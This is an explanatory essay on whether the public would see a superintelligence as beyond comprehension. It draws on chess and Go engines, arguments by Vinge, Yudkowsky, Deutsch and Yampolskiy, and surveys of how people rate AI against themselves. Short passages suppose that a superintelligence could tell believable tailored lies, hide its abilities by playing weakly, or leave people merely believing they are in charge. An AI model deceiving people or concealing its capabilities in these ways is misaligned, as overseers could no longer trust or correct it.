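# Will people see a superintelligence as beyond comprehension? How perceived capability gaps shape the public response to AI

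## What does it mean to see a machine as beyond comprehension?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every area of thinking. People who write about such systems often call them incomprehensible. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, opens with the science fiction author Vernor Vinge's claim that once intelligences greater than our own exist, "the world will pass beyond our understanding". But how the public would see a superintelligence depends on people at least as much as on the machine. People can be baffled by a weak program, or get used to one that outclasses everyone. "Incomprehensible" also covers several different failures of understanding, and a single chess move is enough to show how they differ.

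### A king move and 261 more

ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) presented an endgame in which White has a king, a rook and a knight against a king and two knights. White's only winning move is king to e6, and every other move lets Black draw. After king to e6, White can force checkmate, but against the best defence it takes 262 moves, which was then the longest known win with six pieces on the board.

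The solution came from an endgame database. Programmers such as Ken Thompson and Eugene Nalimov generated every position that can arise with a given set of pieces and marked the ones in which a player is checkmated. They then worked backwards from those, recording who wins each position and in how many moves. With these six pieces and White to move, there are 17,823,400,766 positions, and White can win about 70 percent of them.

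Few people could have predicted the moves. ChessBase printed the first eight and invited readers to write down five candidates for the ninth, where only rook to h7 keeps the win. Nobody could work through 262 moves and all of Black's alternatives by hand, but a computer can check that the database's entries agree with one another. For example, if a position is listed as mate in ten, White must have a move after which every reply leaves mate in nine or fewer. This check lets a person be confident that king to e6 wins.

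The person still has no idea why. White seems to make no progress for dozens of moves, hems in the black knights, then lets them go for another thirty or forty moves. The win takes only 121 moves if the black king starts one square to the side, on a1 instead of b1, and the game is a draw if it starts on a2, b2 or c1. ChessBase thought it quite likely that "nobody will ever understand the point" of the moves, though it said a few decades of intense work might help.

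### Predicting, checking and understanding

"Beyond comprehension" can mean that a person cannot predict what a machine will do, confirm that it is right, or understand why it is right. These failures can occur separately. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen and can justify the move by showing a forced checkmate in twelve moves. An onlooker may not have seen the sacrifice coming, but can play through the twelve moves, confirm the mate and understand why the sacrifice was right. Someone who memorised a 262-move endgame could predict every move without understanding any of them.

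The most famous surprise in computer Go also could not be checked for a while. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Google DeepMind gives AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game a probability of 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, and that it was only about a hundred moves later that the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Even then, the evidence for the move was that AlphaGo won the game, which is weaker evidence than a database entry. Nobody has solved Go, so nobody can prove that the move was the best one.

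Foreseeing a result is often easier than foreseeing the steps that lead to it. *Belief in Intelligence*, an online essay, gives the example of a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport. The passenger cannot guess each turn but knows where the car will end up. Arbital makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all, but can still predict losing. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a smarter system's actions, even knowing its goals. This claim does not rule out predicting the outcome. It also applies only where it is possible to play better than people do, which excludes tic-tac-toe, because a person can already play it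 perfectly.

In a thought experiment from Arbital, an onlooker writes down how likely every legal move seems before each of Deep Blue's moves. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is identical for both opponents, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue suggests that the move is stronger than any she had considered, so her prospects get worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue improves them. What people learn from a surprising output therefore depends on how capable they already think the machine is. The commentators in Seoul at first read Move 37 roughly as they would have read a move by RandomBlue.

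Understanding comes in degrees and can arrive late. Yampolskiy sets a very high bar: a decision is incomprehensible if no human can *completely* understand any fully accurate explanation of it. Most chess players would settle for the gist of the plan. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether top players could get that much from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They searched its internal activity for ideas that did not appear in human games, kept those that a second program could learn, and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture with the rook on the king's side, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters found more of its moves than they had before. With only four players, all of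 them exceptional, the study is weak evidence about ordinary club members. Philosophers dispute whether some ideas lie permanently outside human reach, but the result does mean that "nobody understands this" may be true only for now.

### The gap and the gap people see

Definitions of superintelligence concern performance. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people "in practically every field", and he counted social skill and wisdom among those fields as well as scientific creativity. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, used a somewhat less demanding definition, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The actor Stephen Fry, supporting that campaign, said that the result would "by definition" be a power people could neither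 understand nor control. He may be right, but his claim needs a separate argument, because neither definition mentions understanding and a machine can outperform people without being hard to understand. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than anyone at long division, and people have no trouble understanding its answers.

The capability gap is the real difference in ability between an AI system and a person or group. The perceived capability gap is the difference that people believe exists. It may be larger or smaller than the real gap, or people may be wrong about which side is more capable. Each gap can be large or small, which gives four possible situations.

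In chess today, everyone can see the large gap between engines and human players. According to a chess column in The Spectator, players used to be in awe of the moves of the world's best, and finding the mistakes in them took a lot of work. Now an engine finds them in seconds, and in analysis "truth precedes thinking".

Just before the Seoul match, few people saw the large gap between AlphaGo and human Go players. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, told Scientific American she was "really shocked" to hear that a computer would challenge Lee Sedol, who then lost 4–1. People who expected Lee to win perceived the gap in the wrong direction, because they thought the machine was the weaker player. Their mistake was partly understandable, since experts had judged AlphaGo by the earlier version that beat another professional, Fan Hui. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*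 points out that this version, which had been superseded by the time of the Seoul match, used familiar openings and made mistakes.

A small gap can also look enormous. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes a study by Windschitl, Kruger and Simms in which students estimated their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. The average answer was 6 percent. Ties aside, it should have been 50 percent, because each contest has one winner and one loser. People make a similar mistake about a machine when they take a chatbot's fluent wrong answer for expertise.

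And sometimes a machine can do little, and people recognize that. In 1997, nobody took the Go program Handtalk for a rival to the champions. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, notes that Handtalk was the best Go program in the world that year and won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start.

People can share the same opinion of a machine's ability and still respond to it differently. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, one commentator in Scientific American expected players to want the software for themselves, to find out where their own games had gone wrong. That is a practical response to a superior machine, but another player with the same opinion of AlphaGo might have given up Go.

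### How people misjudge themselves

A perceived gap depends on two estimates, one of the machine and one of oneself, and psychologists have studied the second for decades. Suppose five people take a ten-question quiz and score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The woman who scored 6 guesses that she got 8 and came second. Her guess about her score is overestimation, which means believing that one did better than one did. Her guess about her rank is overplacement, which means believing that one is better relative to others than one is. She placed herself above two people who beat her. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of being right. If she was 80 percent sure of each answer but got only 60 percent right, her confidence exceeded her accuracy, and if this happened over many quizzes, she would be poorly calibrated. This kind of overconfidence is common. Moore and Healy report that when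 people give a range they are 90 percent sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time.

Moore and Healy found that overestimation, rating your own performance too highly, and overplacement, ranking yourself too highly against others, tend to go in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but think they did better. Their explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others.

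In Moore and Healy's model, people can misjudge themselves without vanity, by making sensible guesses from poor information. Suppose a quiz taker expected an average score of 5, but the quiz was very hard and everyone got 2. Her sense of how she did is accurate, but she knows such feelings are unreliable. If quiz difficulty, individual skill or luck, and the error in gut feelings all vary equally, she should give her prior expectation a weight of one third when she estimates her own score and two thirds when she estimates anyone else's. She then puts herself at 3 and the others at 4, so she overestimates her score but still ranks herself too low. After an easy quiz on which everyone got 8, the same weights give 7 for her and 6 for the others.

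If a machine takes the first quiz and answers all ten questions correctly, the real gap between it and the woman who scored 6 is four points. If she knows the machine's score but thinks she scored 8, she sees a gap of two points. If she also thinks the machine scored 8, she sees no gap.

### Awe, denial, habit or nothing at all

There are four competing predictions about how the public will react to a superintelligence. Vinge and Fry expect awe, with people recognising something far above them and feeling that it is beyond them. Another view is that people will deny it. The essay *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* blames hubris, which leads people who have been defeated to tell themselves that they are still the best at something else and would win with more training. A third view is that people will get used to it. The *Superintelligence FAQ* notes that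 an economy which doubles every ten years or so seems normal now but would have seemed inconceivable to someone in the Middle Ages. Finally, people may not notice it. The essay that blames hubris gives the example of a flammable gas that has no smell until somebody adds one.

Several of these reactions look alike. People who have got used to a superior machine and people who have never noticed its superiority will both seem calm, and a survey can tell them apart only by asking what they believe separately from what they feel. People in denial and people who have not noticed both perceive a small gap, but they respond differently to evidence. A lost match should change the mind of someone who had not noticed, while someone in denial will find a reason why the match did not count. A public could also move from one reaction to another, for example by failing to notice for years, being awed for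 a month and then getting used to the machine.

### Forecasting from weaker machines

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody can observe how voters respond to it. In March 2026 Hassabis still described artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system with the full range of human mental abilities, as "on the horizon", and superintelligence lies beyond that. The evidence has to come from how people deal with weaker systems and what they say about imaginary ones. It can still help us forecast how people would respond, because they will be much the same if superintelligence arrives.

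Chess and Go engines, unlike a superintelligence, are superhuman only on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. A loss to such a program is easy to accept partly because it affects nothing outside the game. The essay that blames hubris similarly objects that asking a listener to go from Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to a machine that is as dominant in every action is "a step too far". Games also have clear results. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Chess players therefore found out that machines had overtaken them, but a doctor or a manager might not.

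The speed of progress also matters. Go programs took about eighteen years to get from Handtalk to AlphaGo but, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, only about six months to get from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol. If AI in general improves slowly, people will meet many intermediate systems, and their reactions to each will be some guide to their reactions to the next. After a jump like the one in Go, their opinions about machines would already be out of date.

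The social skill in Bostrom's definition is the hardest difference to allow for, because a chess engine does nothing to shape its opponents' opinion of it. Yampolskiy expects that an advanced AI could tailor its explanations to what particular people can understand and, if it were deceptive, tell them highly believable lies. Its users might then feel sure they had understood it.

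## Would a superintelligence really be beyond human understanding?

Whether people could actually understand a superintelligence is an older dispute, and its participants often mean different things by "understand". Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is mostly about prediction. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the Singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science fiction writers were the first to encounter this problem. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer the present.

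Vinge argued that animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials far faster still, he thought, would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed and which he found hard to describe. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Much of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would be to people as people are to that dog, or would be more like a very fast person.

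### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, thinks people underestimate how far above them a mind could be. In *My Childhood Role Model* he draws the scale of intelligence as most people picture it, running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He then draws a longer scale on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's advantage may come down to minor genetic differences. Yudkowsky writes that a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

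The *Superintelligence FAQ* puts invented numbers on both pictures. Chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein score 30, 60 and 200 in the familiar picture, and closer to 60, 90 and 100 in Yudkowsky's. A computer that gained two points a year would take 70 years to get from village idiot to Einstein in the familiar picture and five in Yudkowsky's. The FAQ favours the shorter estimate because evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million more to get to humans, and Einstein needed no further evolution.

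Measurements are scarce. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that nobody has a good overall metric for comparing species. *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, an online discussion, cites a 1960s psychology paper in which chimpanzees needed 1,310 trials to learn a task, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. On that task the children were slightly closer to the chimpanzees than to the best humans. But this is one old paper about one task, and a five-year-old is a poor stand-in for a dull adult. Yudkowsky's picture therefore rests mainly on anatomy and evolution. These indicate how much the brain's design had to change, but a small change in design can make a large difference to what a brain can do.

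The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be placed on a single scale. Nobody, he says, could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. He therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

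But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not need a single scale. A system that is better than the best people in practically every field is ahead of them however one weighs the fields. Kelly argues that no single system will manage this, because every design involves trade-offs and a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. That is a prediction about engineering, and engineers could prove it wrong. Neither this prediction nor his objection to a single scale gives a reason to expect machines to be comprehensible. Kelly himself thinks people will invent ways of thinking that do not exist in nature, calls this alienness AI's chief asset, and includes in his list of possible minds one whose logic people cannot understand.

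### Forecasting the result without the moves

People can predict some things about an agent far more capable than they are. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing against an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so he would guess the same next move for both in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only his prediction of the result.

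Chess ratings turn that forecast into a number. The Elo system rates players by their wins and losses against one another. A player who leads an opponent by *d* points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If the lead is 400 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, which is about 0.91. If the lead is 800 points, the power of ten is 0.01 and the expected score is about 0.99. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives typical ratings of around 1000 for a beginner and 1800 for a strong club player, and 2795 for Kasparov when he lost to Deep Blue. So the club player should take about 99 points from 100 games against the beginner, and Kasparov should do slightly better than that against the club player.

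The formula doesn't include the position on the board, so no one can work out a player's next move from 0.91 or 0.99. A large lead doesn't make the moves hard to understand either. The club player who beats a beginner 99 times can usually explain afterwards what the beginner did wrong.

Yampolskiy extends the point about Deep Blue to every decision a superintelligence makes, but he accepts that people could still predict it better than chance. Unpredictability alone does not show that a system is clever. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* replied that anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

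Forecasting a result also requires knowing what the player wants. Yudkowsky can bet on Kasparov because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win. Bostrom made a similar argument in reply to Vinge, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He argued that a superintelligence would be very capable of making the world fit its values, so anyone who could work out its builders' values could narrow down what the world would become. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that the laws of physics exclude some futures, however intelligent the machines are.

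Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives a reason to doubt that the goals would stay fixed. David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, argues that an artificial general intelligence, unlike a chess engine, could decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position instead of the win, or could invent a different game. It would treat its objectives as ideas like any others and keep revising them. An Elo forecast would be useless for such a player, however strong it was. So no one can see past Vinge's wall to predict the system's individual steps, and people can't predict the outcome either if they don't know its goals. Vinge himself claimed to see a little way past the wall, predicting that strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves.

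### Explanations too long to follow

A person who cannot predict a decision might still ask the machine to justify it. Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that decides on mortgage applications by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. If it reports every fact and its weight, the explanation is accurate but nobody can use it. Reporting only the two most important facts makes the explanation easy to understand but leaves out 98 others that could have changed the decision. He concludes that a non-trivial explanation cannot be both accurate and understandable.

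He supports this with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. Similarly, some decisions will have no complete description shorter than the data and the model that produced them. This does not show that the decisions people care about are among them, and an incomplete explanation can still help. A mortgage applicant can learn something true and useful from being told that she would have got the loan with a slightly higher income, even if she knows none of the model's weights.

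Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from a given set of axioms. But the theorem applies to any person or machine that reasons from those axioms, so it doesn't show that machines could understand what people can't.

Length is a more serious obstacle. A full justification could be too long for anyone to read, though a computer might still be able to check it. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, a computer can check every step of an argument, so people have to trust the checker and the statement of the theorem but not the system that found the proof. This works because mathematicians can state exactly what would count as a correct answer, which nobody can do for advice on how to run a health service. A minister who received such advice from a superintelligence would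 have to wait for the results or take it on trust, much as ministers do with human advisers. How well people could check a superintelligence would depend heavily on the subject.

### Faster, or different in kind?

Deutsch denies that understanding has any limit. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as we long have with pencil and paper. To claim that we lack something no such aid could supply is to claim that part of the world has no explanation we could ever reach, which he considers an appeal to the supernatural. In a later essay, he argues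 that because any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other, human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, given enough time and memory.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a similar view in *The Singularity Is Far*. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do things that very simple machines called finite automata cannot. Aaronson says that no machine is as far above Turing machines as they are above finite automata, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though sometimes slowly. Minds that thought ten thousand times faster than ours would be impressive, but we could still understand the history they made by playing it in "extreme slow motion".

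Even if people could follow a superintelligence's thinking in slow motion, they would not live long enough to follow much of it. If the machine thought ten thousand times faster than a person, someone who did nothing else for eighty years could follow about three days of its thinking. At the ratio Vinge imagines, a million to one, those eighty years would cover 42 minutes. Kelly objects more generally that all computation is equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, which limit every real computer. Yampolskiy concedes that people might be able to follow a superintelligence given infinite time, but argues that they will fail in practice. He notes that a person can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion.

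He is less convincing when he proposes that humans could not understand any concept requiring an IQ above 250 because nobody has scored that high. IQ tests rank people against other people. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, far beyond what testers could calibrate on a real population, so it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require such a score.

Deutsch expects technology to speed up human thought as well. In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. He also pointed out that people already differ, and asked whether the more than one-fifth of Americans at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless their brains were damaged. He thinks they lack the knowledge and the desire to acquire it, much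 as an acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it.

Even if Deutsch is right, it makes very little difference to a forecast about the public, because people who won't do the work of learning Mandarin are unlikely to do the work of understanding a superintelligence's reasoning. If some people enhance their brains and come to understand the machine, everyone else will find those people hard to follow too.

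The argument from universal computation also has a gap, which several people raised in the online discussion of Deutsch's book. Someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. A kindergarten child could learn the rules for manipulating symbols in Boolean logic, and could in principle work through any program with them, without knowing what any of it was for. So Deutsch needs a further claim, that people are "universal explainers" who can understand any explanation as well as carry out the steps. This claim is hard to test, because if there is an idea that no human can have, no human can offer it as a counterexample.

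History gives Deutsch some support. Yampolskiy quotes an argument for unpredictability which holds that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although they were the same species as the people who lived in it. But they lacked knowledge that later generations acquired, and people with the same kind of brain now learn about electricity and germs at school.

None of this settles the question about Vinge's dog. Deutsch could agree that running a dog's mind faster would never produce a human insight, because he attributes the difference to the program. He told Patel that even an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. He and Vinge disagree about whether any program could surpass ours in the way ours surpasses a dog's, and people have only ever observed the gap between dogs and humans. The limits of human time, memory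 and effort are much better established, and would be enough to stop most people from following most of what a superintelligence did.

### Seeming comprehensible

A system can be beyond people's understanding without seeming so. Yampolskiy illustrates how people explain things across a wide gap in understanding with the example of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. A parent may say that a seed from daddy and an egg from mummy join together in mummy's tummy, which leaves out DNA and fertilisation but gives the child an answer. Yampolskiy adds that a parent could instead give a hopelessly technical answer, and the child might still believe her question had been answered. A superintelligence could explain its decisions to adults in either way. It would seem easy to understand if it told a simple story and profound if it gave a lot of technical detail, though the reasoning behind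 its decision could be the same.

A superintelligence could also hide its abilities. Deutsch notes that an artificial general intelligence able to win at chess could refuse to show it. If a superintelligence played like a club player and wrote like a competent clerk, its users would see nothing that needed explaining. Vinge describes something similar in his most hopeful scenario, in which some people enhance their own minds and others do not. Those who do not would be treated kindly and might be given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves", so that they believed they were in charge of minds whose thoughts they could not follow.

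## Do people think they are smarter than AI?

Most people think highly of their own intelligence even before they compare themselves with AI. In *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence*, Heck, Simons and Chabris (2018) asked 1,838 Americans by telephone in 2009 and another 983 online in 2011 to agree or disagree that they were more intelligent than the average person. The researchers weighted both samples to match the census and found that 65 percent agreed, 23 percent disagreed and the rest did not know. Intelligence test scores fall symmetrically around the average, so only half the population can be above it, and at least 15 percent of Americans were therefore wrong about themselves.

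Many of those who agreed that they were more intelligent than average were right. Among people with a college degree, 73 percent agreed, and by test norms 81 to 84 percent of graduates are above average. People without a degree rated themselves too highly. Among them, 55 percent agreed in the telephone survey and 62 percent agreed online, but only about 47 percent of people whose education stopped at high school score above average. Men agreed more often than women, by about 12 percentage points in both surveys.

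Heck and colleagues consider two explanations other than overconfidence. People may each be thinking of the kind of intelligence they are good at, or they may picture different "average" people. Neither explanation works well for chess players, who know their own ratings on a common scale. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a 2024 study by Heck, Simons, Chabris and a fourth researcher, in which chess players were still overconfident.

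But people can believe they are smarter than their neighbours and still believe that a chatbot is smarter than they are.

### Half of users call the chatbot smarter

In January 2025, Elon University surveyed 500 American adults who used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 49 percent thought the models they used were smarter than themselves, including 26 percent who thought them "a lot smarter" and 23 percent who thought them a little smarter. Another 18 percent thought the models were about as smart as they were, and the remaining third thought the models were less smart or did not know.

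Thirty percent of women called the models a lot smarter than themselves, compared with 20 percent of men. With about 250 people of each sex, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about nine points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Its direction is consistent with Heck and colleagues' finding that women are less likely than men to call themselves more intelligent than average. The gap may therefore reflect how men and women see themselves rather than how they see ChatGPT. Graduates were more likely than other users to call the models a lot less smart than themselves, which also fits this explanation.

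Elon University put the question only to people who used the models, who made up 52 percent of American adults at the time, so about a quarter of all adults were users who thought a model was smarter than they were. Some non-users may have thought so too. A survey of users alone would still leave out about half of adults today. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 51 percent of adults said they did not use chatbots.

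The closest equivalent to Elon's question for the whole population is a July 2026 YouGov poll, which asked 1,110 American adult citizens how AI compares with various people at thinking. According to *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33 percent said that AI thinks better than the average person, 29 percent said worse and 25 percent said about the same. Respondents were also more likely to rate AI above themselves than below. People who used AI a lot rated it more highly than people who rarely or never did, so Elon's figures are probably higher than they would be for all adults.

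Neither survey found that most people claimed to be smarter than AI. This contrasts strikingly with the 65 percent who claimed to be smarter than the average person, even allowing for the years between the surveys.

### Three questions ahead on trivia

"Smarter" can mean many things, so one useful test is to ask people to estimate scores on specific questions. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT launched, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues paid 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, the workers estimated how many questions they and another player had answered correctly. The other player was an AI system for some workers and a person with a name such as Anna or Felix for the rest. Workers could earn a bonus for judging the other player accurately.

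A third of the workers never saw any scores, so their estimates show what they expected in advance. On average, they estimated that the AI scored 3.0 questions higher than they did and that the other person scored 0.8 higher. The 0.8 gap fits Moore and Healy's finding that people tend to place themselves below others on hard tasks. The additional 2.2 for the AI came from telling people that the other player was an AI.

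The remaining workers saw the real scores after every set. Kelly and colleagues had matched the AI systems to the human players on each topic, so accurate ratings would have been about the same for both. The workers' ratings improved quickly over the first four to six sets and then more or less stopped improving. After all 16 sets, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 questions above an equally good person, and a low-scoring AI about 0.2 above its human equivalent. They also showed the reverse of overplacement, rating low scorers of both kinds as roughly level with themselves when those players got about three fewer questions right per set than the average worker did.

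When the workers thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for another person but hardly changed it for the AI. They seem to have assumed that questions they found hard would also be hard for Anna, but not for the AI.

Trivia is a narrow test, however. Each question has one right answer, usually already written down somewhere, and people have long relied on reference books and search engines to hold more facts than they can remember. About two-thirds of Elon's users said they used language models like search engines. When Elon asked them who was smarter, many may have been thinking of who knew more.

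The opinion may spread from facts to other abilities. The workers in the trivia experiment were much more likely to expect an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others than to expect this of a person, although the real scores varied between topics in nearly the same way for both. But all four topics were quiz material, and nobody asked the workers whether the AI could write a better poem or give a friend better advice than they could.

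### Judgement, emotion and creativity

In the July 2026 poll, YouGov also asked whether AI was better or worse than people at three kinds of question. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44 percent said AI was better and 18 percent said it was worse, which agrees with the trivia experiment. Opinion was more evenly split on complex reasoning, where 33 percent rated AI better and 28 percent rated it worse. For creativity, 25 percent rated AI better and 37 percent rated it worse.

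The results for moral judgement are less favourable still, though they measure trust rather than perceived ability, and a person may distrust a machine that she considers very able. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 47 percent trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, 38 percent to create original ideas, 32 percent to make unbiased decisions, and 23 percent to make ethical ones. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than people. Only 3 percent chose AI alone, while 81 percent wanted AI and a human together.

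How people rate AI's emotional abilities depends heavily on what they are asked. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 200 participants rated how far current AI agents can build rapport and trust with humans, and about 60 percent chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale. But only 22 percent of users in Elon's survey said that their main model seemed to express empathy. The two results are compatible, since a chatbot could win people's trust without appearing to feel anything for them. Neither result shows how large a gap people perceive between AI and themselves, because the participants did not compare the machine's social skills with their own.

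In another poll, YouGov asked people how AI would compare with professionals in ten years, and the answers varied by task. For translating languages, 57 percent expected AI to be better and 14 percent expected it to be worse. For creating software, 44 percent expected it to be better and 19 percent worse. Respondents were evenly split on diagnosing medical conditions, with 32 percent expecting AI to be better and 32 percent worse.

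Some of these ratings may have little to do with what respondents have seen AI do. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports that people's scores for the logic of a text depended mainly on their existing views of AI's reasoning, and less on how the text was written. A person who believes that machines cannot really reason could give a machine's sound argument a lower score.

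### Judging oneself after getting help

People who work with a chatbot tend to overestimate their joint performance. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems of the kind used in the American Law School Admission Test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. On average, participants thought they had solved 16.50 problems but had solved 12.98. A large earlier sample who worked on the same problems without help averaged 9.45.

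Before and after the test, participants also guessed how many problems they would solve without AI and how many ChatGPT would solve without them. Their average guesses, out of 20, were:

| | Guess before | Guess after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (earlier sample) |
| Person with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Every guess was too high, but guesses about ChatGPT were off by more than guesses about unaided people. By the end, participants thought ChatGPT would beat them by 6.1 problems if each worked alone, up from 4.9 at the start. The real gap was about 4.2, assuming they would have done as well as the earlier sample. They may well have done better, since two-thirds had university degrees, in which case the real gap was smaller and they exaggerated it more.

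A popular explanation of why AI makes people overconfident is that they judge their own ability by what they produce with its help, so polished work makes them feel more capable than they are. Koch (2026) proposes this in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment. If this is right, participants should have rated their unaided ability higher after the test than before. Their guess about their unaided ability did not change, but their guess about how many problems ChatGPT would solve rose by more than one. They seem to have overrated their joint score mostly because they overrated ChatGPT.

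The session took only 42 minutes on average, and longer use could have other effects. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a system that expressed high confidence stayed more confident after they stopped using it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's fluent answers also remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work.

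Participants rarely checked ChatGPT's answers to the logic problems. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's account of the published research, reports that most users seldom sent more than one message per problem and often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. The participants with the most technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately.

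Psychologists have often found that the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and found that the effect disappeared among people using ChatGPT. In the raw averages, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated its score by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. But luck produces some of that difference in any test, because people who score badly by chance land in the bottom group without lowering their opinion of themselves.

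Practice with AI does not always lead to overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people practised with or without an AI assistant, then predicted their scores on a final test scored out of 6. On average, every group underestimated their scores by half a point to one point, and the differences between groups were too small to rule out chance. The inflated estimates on the law school problems may therefore be limited to work people do with a chatbot, and may not carry over to what they expect of themselves later.

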